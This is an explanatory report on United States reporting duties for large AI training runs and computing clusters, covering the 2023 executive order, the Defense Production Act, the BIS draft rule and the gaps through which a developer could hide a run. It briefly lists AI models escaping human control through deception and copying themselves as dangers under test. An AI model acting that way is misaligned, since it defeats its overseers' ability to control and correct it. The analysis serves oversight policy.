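# Reporting duties for large AI training runs and computing clusters in the United States

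## Training compute and why the government wanted reports on it

Since 2023 the United States government and several states have asked companies to report on the large computing jobs that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the machines used for those jobs, and the dangers of the resulting models. The first federal duty came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. A draft rule that would have turned the order's requirement into regular quarterly reports never took effect. As of December 2026, the only binding duties come from state law. California's are in force, and New York's and Illinois's begin in January 2027. A bill for a national scheme is pending in Congress.

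Nearly all of these measures apply only above 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Both the threshold and the desire for reports stem from how companies build the models.

### How a training run works

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, in an arrangement called the architecture. When training begins, the numbers hold no useful information. A computer gives the model a piece of data, such as a passage of text without its next word, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve similar predictions. After an enormous number of repetitions, the numbers hold enough of the patterns in the data for the model to write prose or computer code. This process is called a training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that was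 to receive the federal reports, defined the term broadly in its draft rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power.

Training is mostly multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition is one operation. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) counts both floating-point operations, on numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation, and integer operations, on whole numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use "compute" only for the total over the whole run and warn against confusing it with a machine's speed, which is measured in operations per second. One Nvidia A100, a standard AI processor of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion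 operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of them would need roughly a year at full speed to reach 10^26.

Developers first pre-train a model on a large and varied body of data, then train it further in post-training. Post-training includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Yet by the estimates they cite, improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Since 2024, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have both become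 more important relative to pre-training.

Running a finished model is called inference. The computer passes a user's question through the parameters to produce an answer, without changing the parameters. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a developer can get better results from the same parameters by using more computation to let the model reason at length or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons longer and makes repeated attempts. None of the existing compute-threshold rules the paper compares imposes an obligation for running a model.

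### Why compute became the trigger

A government that wants early warning of risky models can ask about training compute, which a developer can estimate before the run begins from the model's design and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler point out that companies make these estimates anyway, because a leading run ties up tens of thousands of chips that must be budgeted for. Ideally the government would ask about the risk itself, but nobody can measure that in advance, and a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists.

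Another attraction of a compute threshold is that few developers can afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, against $7 million for 10^25. They assumed an optimistic rental price for the chips and left out salaries and any computing beyond pre-training. University groups and start-ups will seldom spend that much, so they need no separate exemption. When BIS published its draft in September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. However, the amount of computation that a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every two years, which makes the same run affordable to smaller firms over time.

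Compute also roughly tracks capability, which is the most important and most disputed part of the argument. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which show that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls in a regular way as pre-training compute rises. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because people misuse them, because the models pursue aims their makers did not intend, or because more people rely on them. Heim and Koessler concede that every step in this inference, from compute to loss to capability to risk, is loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

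They claim that training compute still works better than the alternatives as a first filter. A developer might lower a model's benchmark score without making the model much weaker, but using less compute with the same methods does weaken it. The data center's owner can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

The critics challenge the phrase "with the same methods" because methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 paper, describes how better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability. It also describes distillation, in which a developer uses an existing model to teach a new one and reaches similar ability with much less compute. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *The California Report on Frontier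 AI Policy* (2025) lists many of the same defects and adds that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute. It nonetheless reaches a conclusion close to Heim and Koessler's, that if a law uses compute thresholds at all, they may work best as a low-cost first screen for organizations that deserve a closer look.

It seems right for a reporting threshold to err on the side of requiring too many reports. An unnecessary report takes a company some staff time. Missing a model that should be reported is a more serious error, because nobody learns that a report is missing.

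### What developers knew and governments did not

The case for reporting is that developers have information the government lacks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made this case while the 2023 order was still new, describing an "information deficit between industry and government". Developers know what they are building, on what hardware, and how it behaved in testing, while officials depend largely on what developers choose to tell them. The paper says new technology has often caught regulators off guard, and gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models (broad, general-purpose ones). Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and financial regulators get privileged access to new products, but there was little comparable access for AI. Public records did not fill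 the gap. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but they covered only harm caused by systems already in use, not near misses or foreseeable dangers.

Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report on how they build and deploy their systems, on risks and harms, and on safeguards. The first category includes current and upcoming training runs, with their architecture, compute, data and training objectives. Only the government would receive this information, because competitors could profit from it. Reports on test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submitted reports of their own.

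The authors acknowledged that developers may misreport, by accident or on purpose, and that agencies may lack the staff to interpret the reports. They also noted that a duty to hand over test results may lead a company to test less. To counter misreporting, they suggested legal penalties and independent auditors. Their evidence was mostly analogy with aviation, finance and health care, and they had no published results from an AI reporting scheme. Three of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind or did the work there, so the case for reporting came partly from inside the industry. Heim was also an author, so the argument for reports and the argument for using compute to trigger them came partly from the same people.

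The government's reasons mostly concerned military supply. In the Federal Register notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the defense industry would need these models, so officials had to know how many companies were developing them, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. It wanted to know how companies tested their models for reliability, because defense equipment often leaves little margin for error, and how well they protected the models against cyberattack. It also asked companies to report any dangerous abilities found in testing, such as help with biological weapons. In the BIS press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, described the scheme as a system "to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". All of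 these purposes depend on companies answering truthfully, and BIS did not list detecting hidden runs among them.

### Runs, clusters and finished models

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the usual demands on AI companies into notice before a large training run, information about security, reports of large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. Security matters at every stage, but the other demands each concern a run, a cluster or a finished model, and a report on one of these may not cover the others.

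Under the 2023 order, companies had to report on training runs, computing clusters and finished models. A report on a training run can reach the government before the run starts, and it may concern a run that fails or a model that the developer never releases. A report on a computing cluster describes many machines connected by fast networking so that they can train one model together. It shows what the owner could do but not what the owner is doing because, as Heim and Koessler remark, the same machines can run models as well as train them. A report on a finished model covers what the model can do and its risks, including how it failed in testing and what the developer did about that. It can hold the most detail, but it comes only after training is over.

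BIS issued a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, and published its draft rule that September. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as a proposal that never became final (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Executive Order 14148 revoked the order behind the rule on January 20, 2025, according to a presidential letter to Congress (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Federal policy since then has relied largely on cooperation. An order of June 2026 invites developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine certain new models before other trusted partners receive them (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

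The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create federal duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as closely related state laws. The bill was introduced on July 23, 2026, and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the bills it counted had reached the House floor.

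| Instrument | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order) | Signature October 30, 2023 | No force since January 20, 2025 |
| BIS survey of developers | Issue January 26, 2024 | Over; the order behind it is gone |
| BIS draft rule (the 2024 proposed rule) | Publication September 11, 2024 | Never became final |
| California SB 53 | Effect from January 2026 | In force |
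| New York RAISE Act | Effect from January 1, 2027 | Law, not yet in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Effect from January 2027 | Law, not yet in effect |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduction July 23, 2026 | Bill, pending in the House |

All of these instruments depend first on the developer or the owner of the machines reporting what they are doing. An organization that prefers secrecy might keep its best model for internal use, or use its AI systems to design their successors, and gain a long lead without releasing a product that outsiders would notice. Some of that work would require a large new training run, and some might not. Would outsiders learn through any of these instruments that an organization was secretly training or improving its own AI?

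## The 2023 executive order and the Defense Production Act

Most of the 2023 order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also reached private companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to begin requiring reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters within 90 days, by January 28, 2024. Commerce would compel these reports under the Defense Production Act, using a power that Congress had given the president during the Korean War.

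### What developers had to report

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. Under the order's definition, such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data (generally by predicting parts of the data, without human labels) and works in many different settings. It must also be very good, or easy to make very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if the version that customers use has safeguards. That makes sense, because the developer still has the version without them.

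A company with such a model had to report any ongoing or planned activity related to training, developing or producing it, and the physical and cyber protections for the training process. It also had to report who owned the model's weights, who held them, and how it protected them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent.

Companies also had to give the government their results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four dangers, which were helping non-state groups with biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing "real or virtual events", and the possibility that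 a model might copy or spread itself. They also had to describe what they had done to reduce these dangers. The interim wording did not require companies to run tests, so a company that did not test for a danger had no results to report. Kolt and colleagues worried that this would discourage testing.

These duties applied whether or not a model was released, so they covered models meant only for internal use. On paper, this made section 4.2 a fairly strong tool against secret development. But it did not explicitly require companies to report how they used their models internally, or whether they did automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and improve AI systems. A developer that used one model to help build the next might have had to report this as an activity "related to" developing the new model, but the wording was unclear, and a company with something to hide would interpret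 it narrowly.

The duty to report models also applied only to "companies", while the duty to report computing clusters extended to individuals and any other organization. A university or private foundation with a large enough cluster would have had to report it, but could have argued that it did not have to report any model it developed.

### Clusters and the interim thresholds

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report it, along with its location and total computing power, but did not have to report what it was used for.

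Commerce was to decide how large a model or cluster had to be before these duties applied, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, the order set the threshold for models at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, on machines in one data center with fast links between them. The law firm Morrison Foerster calculated in *The AI Executive Order* (November 2023) that this equals about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

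The firm also compared the model threshold of 10^26 operations with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, or about 318 times fewer. According to a person at the White House briefing, an official said that existing models would fall below the threshold and that the next generation of leading models probably would not.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, and GPT-3 was trained with about three times that much compute. The order does not explain the difference, but the drafters presumably thought that a specialized model could become dangerous in biology with far less training than a general one.

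The lower threshold is hard to reconcile with the rest of Section 4.2. The section calls for reports about dual-use foundation models, which learn from broad data and work across many contexts, and a model trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences may do neither. Morrison Foerster suggested that the order automatically treats any model above a threshold as a dual-use foundation model. That is the simplest way to make the provisions consistent, though a developer of a small biological model could have contested it. The section is also inconsistent about timing, because the interim test refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, while the duty extends to training that has not begun.

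Morrison Foerster expected that some companies would be tempted to stay just below the thresholds to avoid sharing sensitive information. The firm compared this to Nvidia designing chips that fell just under the limit after the US restricted exports of advanced chips.

Section 4.2(c) also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. For this provision, the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than the Defense Production Act. The report would have come from the cloud company, which has less reason than the developer to conceal a training run. The order had no equivalent provision for American customers.

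### Section 705

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 so that the government could steer private industry toward wartime needs. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president put government contracts ahead of a company's other orders, Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and general powers. The power to demand information is in section 705 of Title VII (50 U.S.C. 4555).

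Section 705 entitles the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" seem to allow a mandatory questionnaire without a new regulation. The president can require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. In principle, federal officials could inspect a data center and question its engineers under oath. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order used only the power to require reports.

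Executive Order 13603 delegates many of the president's powers under the Act to the heads of departments, and the 2023 order assigned this task to Commerce. The Congressional Research Service also discusses the delegation in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

The power covers only information that the president considers necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The president must also issue regulations ensuring that an inquiry starts only after a competent official has defined its scope and purpose, and only if no federal agency already has adequate data on the subject.

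If a person refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience of that order as contempt. Under section 706, the government can also seek an injunction against someone who has violated the Act or is about to. A person who willfully fails to do what section 705 or a rule under it requires commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine was $1,000 until 1992.

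A $10,000 fine is trivial next to the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated as the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations. Prison for an executive or a court order against the company would be more serious. But the crime requires willfulness, so prosecutors would have to show more than a careless omission, and they could bring a case only if they knew that something had gone unreported.

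Under the confidentiality rule, officials may not publish or disclose information that the president deems confidential, or that its supplier asks them to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to report. The rule removes a good reason for companies to resist reporting, since competitors should never see their answers. It also prevents researchers, journalists and rival developers from checking those answers.

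### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recently Congress has renewed it for months at a time. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, the Act lapsed from October to November 2025, and the annual defense law of December 2025 then extended it to September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text of a stopgap spending bill, moves the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the House cleared the bill on September 1 and that it became law the next day.

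As of December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act is due to expire in six days. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a companion bill as of mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The president's power to demand information might continue after the Act expires. Section 705 grants it while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". However, a note in the United States Code refers readers to the Act's general expiry clause for when section 705 itself ends, so a company would have grounds to dispute a demand made during those two years.

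### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent out its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. NIST's testing guidance was not due until late July, so the order's interim list of dangers still determined which red-team results companies had to report.

BIS has not published the names of the companies that received the survey or any of their answers, and the confidentiality rule would keep those answers private if a company asked. The closest thing to a published result is the draft rule's estimate that zero to 15 companies exceed its thresholds. Because that range includes zero, it does not show whether any company had reported a run above 10^26 operations. No public record shows whether BIS checked any answer against other evidence.

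The survey may still have been useful to officials, because companies that answered honestly would have disclosed models they never intended to release, which the public would not have known about. But a company could have hidden such a model by leaving it out of its answers, and BIS would have needed another source to detect the omission.

### The legal objections

Morrison Foerster noted in 2023 that a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to compel private parties, and it left open whether the Defense Production Act supplied that authority. In *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that it did not. Mehra's argument starts from the text of section 705, which lets the president collect information needed to enforce or administer the Act. The Act exists to secure the goods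 and services that national defense requires. Its definition of national defense is broad but limited, and includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness.

Mehra notes that presidents have used the Act to expand mining in the 1950s, fund synthetic fuel research in the 1970s and speed up the supply of vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case the country needed more of a physical product. AI was not scarce, and Mehra cites more than $214 billion in AI revenue in the year after the order. In her view, the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation, which is not the Act's purpose. She suggests that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read general statutory language as granting powers of great economic or political significance.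 She also relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear connection between an executive order and the purposes of the statute behind it.

The government's reply begins with the stated purpose of section 4.2, which is to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS added the argument about military supply in its 2024 draft rule.

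The sentence Congress added in 2003 supports this argument, because an industry study does not require a shortage. Mehra quotes it, but her case depends on the older language about enforcing and administering the Act. She also takes the order's aims from its opening sections, which cover fraud, discrimination and the labeling of AI content, although the reporting duty has its own stated purpose.

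The government seems to have the better argument on training runs, weights and clusters, because which companies can train advanced models, where their machines are and whether a foreign government could steal the weights are fairly ordinary questions about industrial capacity. The requirement to report red-team results is harder to defend this way. A model's ability to influence "real or virtual events" has little to do with supply, unless one accepts BIS's point that a military buyer needs to know how a product fails. Mehra concedes that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her dispute is therefore largely with the aims of the 2023 order, and a president with different aims could use much the same power.

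A company could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Mehra raises this objection, and it looks weak against section 4.2, because companies routinely file factual reports with agencies and these reports would have gone to officials under a confidentiality rule. The objection would be stronger against a law that forced developers to tell the public their views on the dangers of their own products. No court ruled on either objection while the order was in force.

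### What ended in January 2025

When the executive order was revoked on January 20, 2025, Commerce was no longer instructed to require reports, and the interim thresholds ceased to have effect. The draft rule no longer had an order to implement. Developers no longer had to report new training runs to the government.

The rescission did not change section 705, so while the Act remains in force, a president could order another survey of AI developers about their training runs without a vote in Congress. If a company sued, the government would have to face Mehra's objections. BIS still surveys industry, and according to a November 2026 Department of War announcement carried by Newsroom America and filed under the Defense Production Act, the bureau will question about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

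The rescission probably did not excuse past violations. Section 706 preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before an order under the Act ended. A company that willfully ignored the survey in 2024 could still face charges, at least in theory.

### Voluntary access since June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published by the White House on June 2, 2026, is mostly about cybersecurity. Section 3 gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". Classified tests measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

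Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may offer the government up to 30 days of early access, ahead of partners such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that the section does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

The order does not mention training runs, computing clusters or internal use. The closest phrase is "model(s) under development", which appears only in the provision that lets developers ask whether their models qualify. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release to partners, so a developer that intends to keep its model to itself is never expected to come forward under the framework.

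Selecting models by tested ability has an advantage over a compute threshold, because a model that reached dangerous skill with less than 10^26 operations could still qualify. But the tests cover only cyber skills, so a model that is remarkably good at AI research but ordinary at hacking might not qualify. The government can also test only the models that it knows about and can use.

The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also expected that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. The government could learn something about training this way, but only from developers that had chosen to cooperate. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were similar. They gave NIST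 access to major new models before and after public release, but did not include every leading company or make test results public.

The government can act more forcefully once it knows about a model. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It suggests that Congress consider the voluntary order alongside such measures.

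A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, deals more directly with computing clusters. It directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this work could include sharing information and joint testing. Officials may learn a good deal about particular sites through such cooperation, but it does not replace the 2023 order's requirement that owners report where their clusters are and how much computing power they have.

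## The 2024 proposed rule: who would file, when and what

BIS chose which companies received its January 2024 survey, as it normally does for industry surveys, so a developer unknown to the bureau would not have received one. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) that under the existing survey regulations, nobody has to respond until BIS issues a survey. The draft rule of September 2024 would have added section 702.7 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under that section, developers and cluster owners would have had to notify BIS every quarter without waiting for a survey, and BIS would then have sent them questions.

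### Who had to file

The duty would apply to any "covered U.S. person": a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, an entity organized under the law of the United States or any jurisdiction within it (including the entity's foreign branches), or any individual located in the country. The proposed rule also defined "company" to include universities, research centers and other organized groups, which would close the gap the 2023 order left for nonprofit developers.

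The draft was less clear about foreign operations. A foreign branch is part of the American company, while a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under foreign law, and Winston & Strawn noted that BIS did not mention subsidiaries. An American developer could have trained a model through an Irish subsidiary and argued that the subsidiary, which had no duty to file, had conducted the run. It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered a foreign company using a data center in Texas. Winston & Strawn took the definition to include foreign entities located in the United States, but the text refers to "any person (individual)", which suggests that it does not.

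Covered persons would have to file only if they engaged in "applicable activities" or planned to do so within six months. An applicable activity would be either a training run of more than 10^26 operations or the acquisition, development or possession of a computing cluster above a size limit. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The proposed rule would have required companies to file for "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so a company could not have avoided filing by claiming that its model was too harmless or too specialized to count as a dual-use foundation model. That term appeared only in the questions BIS would send after a company filed.

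BIS also defined "knowledge", borrowing from export control law, so that a person who is aware of a high probability that something will happen counts as knowing it. Winston & Strawn called the definition's inclusion "ominous" and thought it might place a heavy burden on companies to warn the government of their plans. But the word does not appear in any of the draft's filing requirements. The definition may be left over from an earlier version, or BIS may have meant to use it in the final rule.

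### The filing calendar

Notices would be due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each would have to identify the applicable activities planned for the following six months, so the April 15 notice would cover plans up to October 15. Because successive notices would overlap by three months, a run planned well in advance would normally appear in at least two.

After receiving a notice, BIS would send questions, and the filer would have 30 calendar days to answer all of them. The draft set no deadline for BIS to send the questions. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the filer would have 14 days to submit a revised version, and BIS could keep sending it back until it was complete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the filer would have seven days to reply but could ask for more time.

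A company that had filed a notice and then had nothing more to report would still have to email BIS each quarter to affirm this. After seven such affirmations in a row, it could stop until it had a new activity to report. The rule's text limits this duty to past filers. In the preamble, the explanation that an agency publishes ahead of a rule's text, BIS wrote more loosely that covered persons with nothing to report would have to affirm this every quarter, which taken literally would include every American citizen.

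The affirmations would have kept known developers on BIS's list for almost two years after their last notice. BIS could have noticed if one of them stopped emailing, but it would have had no reason to expect an email from a developer that had never filed.

If the rule had been in force in 2025, a company that decided in March to start a large run in August and finish it at the end of November would have had to list the run in its April 15 notice. If BIS had sent questions on April 22, the answers would have been due on May 22. Even with one round of corrections and one of clarifications, BIS could have had a full account of the run well before it started. The company would have listed the run again on July 15 and October 15. If it then did nothing else above the thresholds, it would have owed affirmations from January 15, 2026 through July 15, 2027.

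Suppose the company decided on April 20 to train a model, started on June 1 and finished on July 10. It would have had no plan to report on April 15, and the run would already have ended by July 15.

| Notice due | Looks ahead to | Run decided in March, August to November | Run decided April 20, June 1 to July 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | October 15 | Planned, so listed | Not yet decided |
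| July 15 | January 15 | Planned, so listed | Finished five days earlier |
| October 15 | April 15 | Under way, so listed | Finished |
| January 15 | July 15 | Finished | Finished |

A 40-day run is short for this amount of compute, but possible. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) calculated that a cluster with the computing power specified in the 2023 order could perform 10^26 operations in 11 days. That assumes the machines run at their theoretical maximum speed, which they do not in practice, but a 40-day run needs less than a third of that speed.

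It is probably less realistic for a company to decide on a run of this size and start it within six weeks, because it has to budget for the chips and would normally have a plan early enough to report. A company that already owned enough chips could move faster. It could also claim to have decided later than it did, and the draft rule did not require it to keep a record of when it decided.

### Past runs

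The preamble and section 702.7 differ on whether BIS would have been told about the June run. In the preamble, BIS said that companies would report activities "that occurred during that quarter" as well as those planned for the next six months. By that description, the July 15 notice would have included the run, since most of it took place in the second quarter. But section 702.7 would require companies to identify activities planned for the six months after the notice, and would not require them to list finished runs.

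Parts of the text do support the preamble. The duty to file covers anyone who "engages in" an applicable activity, not just anyone who plans one. BIS also labeled April 15 as the date for the first quarter, which had ended two weeks earlier, and that makes more sense if the notice looks back. A developer that had filed before would have had trouble staying silent about an activity it finished on July 10, because on July 15 it would have had to either report something or affirm that it had no applicable activities. A developer filing for the first time would not have had to make that choice.

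Commentators read the draft differently. Chaudhry took it to cover activities in the quarter just ended. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, described only a duty to report plans. BIS could have settled the question with a few words in the final rule. Without them, a company that wanted to hide a finished run would have had a plausible argument for not reporting it.

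Even under the broader reading, BIS would have learned about the June run only after the model existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in its comment that any company that unexpectedly decided on a run above the threshold should tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week (MIRI 2024). The company in the example would then have reported its run by about April 27, five weeks before the run began. MIRI added that this might remove an incentive to start risky runs just after filing a report. That incentive matters mostly to companies that plan late or are willing to lie about when they planned, because a company that already planned such a run would have had to include it in the report.

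### What BIS would ask

BIS's questions had to cover four topics. Three came almost word for word from the 2023 order: training activities, the ownership and possession of model weights, and red-team results, along with the protective measures for each. The fourth was open-ended, covering other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS also reserved the right to ask about topics not on the list. Bullock considered this flexibility one of the most important features of the rule because BIS could change its questions as the technology changed, whereas its earlier industry studies had usually been one-time assessments.

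BIS could have used this freedom to ask about automated AI research. MIRI urged it to ask how companies were using AI models to speed up their own research and development. MIRI also suggested asking about new training methods, recent breakthroughs well beyond public knowledge, and companies' internal forecasts of what their models would soon be able to do. Truthful answers would have helped officials a great deal in judging whether a company was quietly improving its own AI. But BIS would have sent questions only to companies that had filed a notice, so a developer that progressed without a run above 10^26 operations or a large new cluster would never have received them.

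The survey that BIS sent out in January 2024 seems to have covered more than compute and security, judging by a comment letter from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 member companies. The letter does not quote any of the survey's questions, but SIIA (2024) asked BIS to update the benchmarks used to measure general performance and to be more precise about which dangerous behaviors the questions on model evaluations were meant to find. It thought BIS should focus on whether companies had the right safeguards rather than on the idea of a "pause" in development. It also asked for questions that reflected the limited role of outside evaluators, who can inform a company's decisions but are not usually in a position to judge whether a model is fit for release.

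### The burden on companies

BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It described the companies above its thresholds, 15 at most, as well-resourced technology firms. It also said the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the number of filers to grow with the industry, though it could limit that growth by raising the thresholds.

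Three trade associations criticized BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours. They divided it among 15 companies and got about 333 hours each per year, or roughly two weeks of one person's work per quarter. The Computer & Communications Industry Association said that BIS "vastly underestimates" the time involved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had surveyed its members, said a report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand for compute, and give legal advice. Neither these two groups nor the third, SIIA, offered an estimate of its own.

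The 333 hours that the Chamber called the maximum per company is the lowest average that the estimate allows. If only five companies had to file, they would spend an average of 1,000 hours each. The cost would still be small for firms of this kind. At $500 an hour, 333 hours come to about $167,000 a year, or about 0.24% of Heim and Koessler's $70 million estimate for a training run at the threshold. Even a burden ten times larger would come to only about 2.4%. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also called the costs minimal compared with those of developing the models.

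The associations had better grounds for complaining that the duties were unclear. The Chamber asked whether a company had to report the same cluster again every quarter. The text of the rule suggests that it did not, since acquiring a cluster is an applicable activity but continuing to own one is not, but BIS never said so explicitly. CCIA (2024), the computer and communications group, wanted companies to be able to simply affirm that a previously reported model or cluster was still in operation. BIS had said in the preamble that companies with no changes could send a simple notification, but it had not put this in the text of the rule. CCIA also found the definition of a training run unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report.

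### How often to report

CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to respond.

Two reports a year could have worked, because each would look six months ahead to the date of the next. Annual reports would have needed a look-ahead of at least a year, which none of the three associations proposed. With a six-month look-ahead, a notice filed on January 15 would cover plans only through July 15, so a company already planning a run from September to December would not have to report it until the following January, after the run was over. MIRI supported quarterly notices and said that anything less frequent than every six months would be insufficient. It thought the interval should depend on how long large training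 runs typically take, and might have to shrink as AI systems became better at AI research.

The extra 30 days could also move the deadline for answers past the end of a training run. If a company listed a 40-day run on July 15, started it on July 20 and received BIS's questions on July 22, its answers would be due on August 21, about a week before the run ended. With 60 days to reply, they would be due on September 20.

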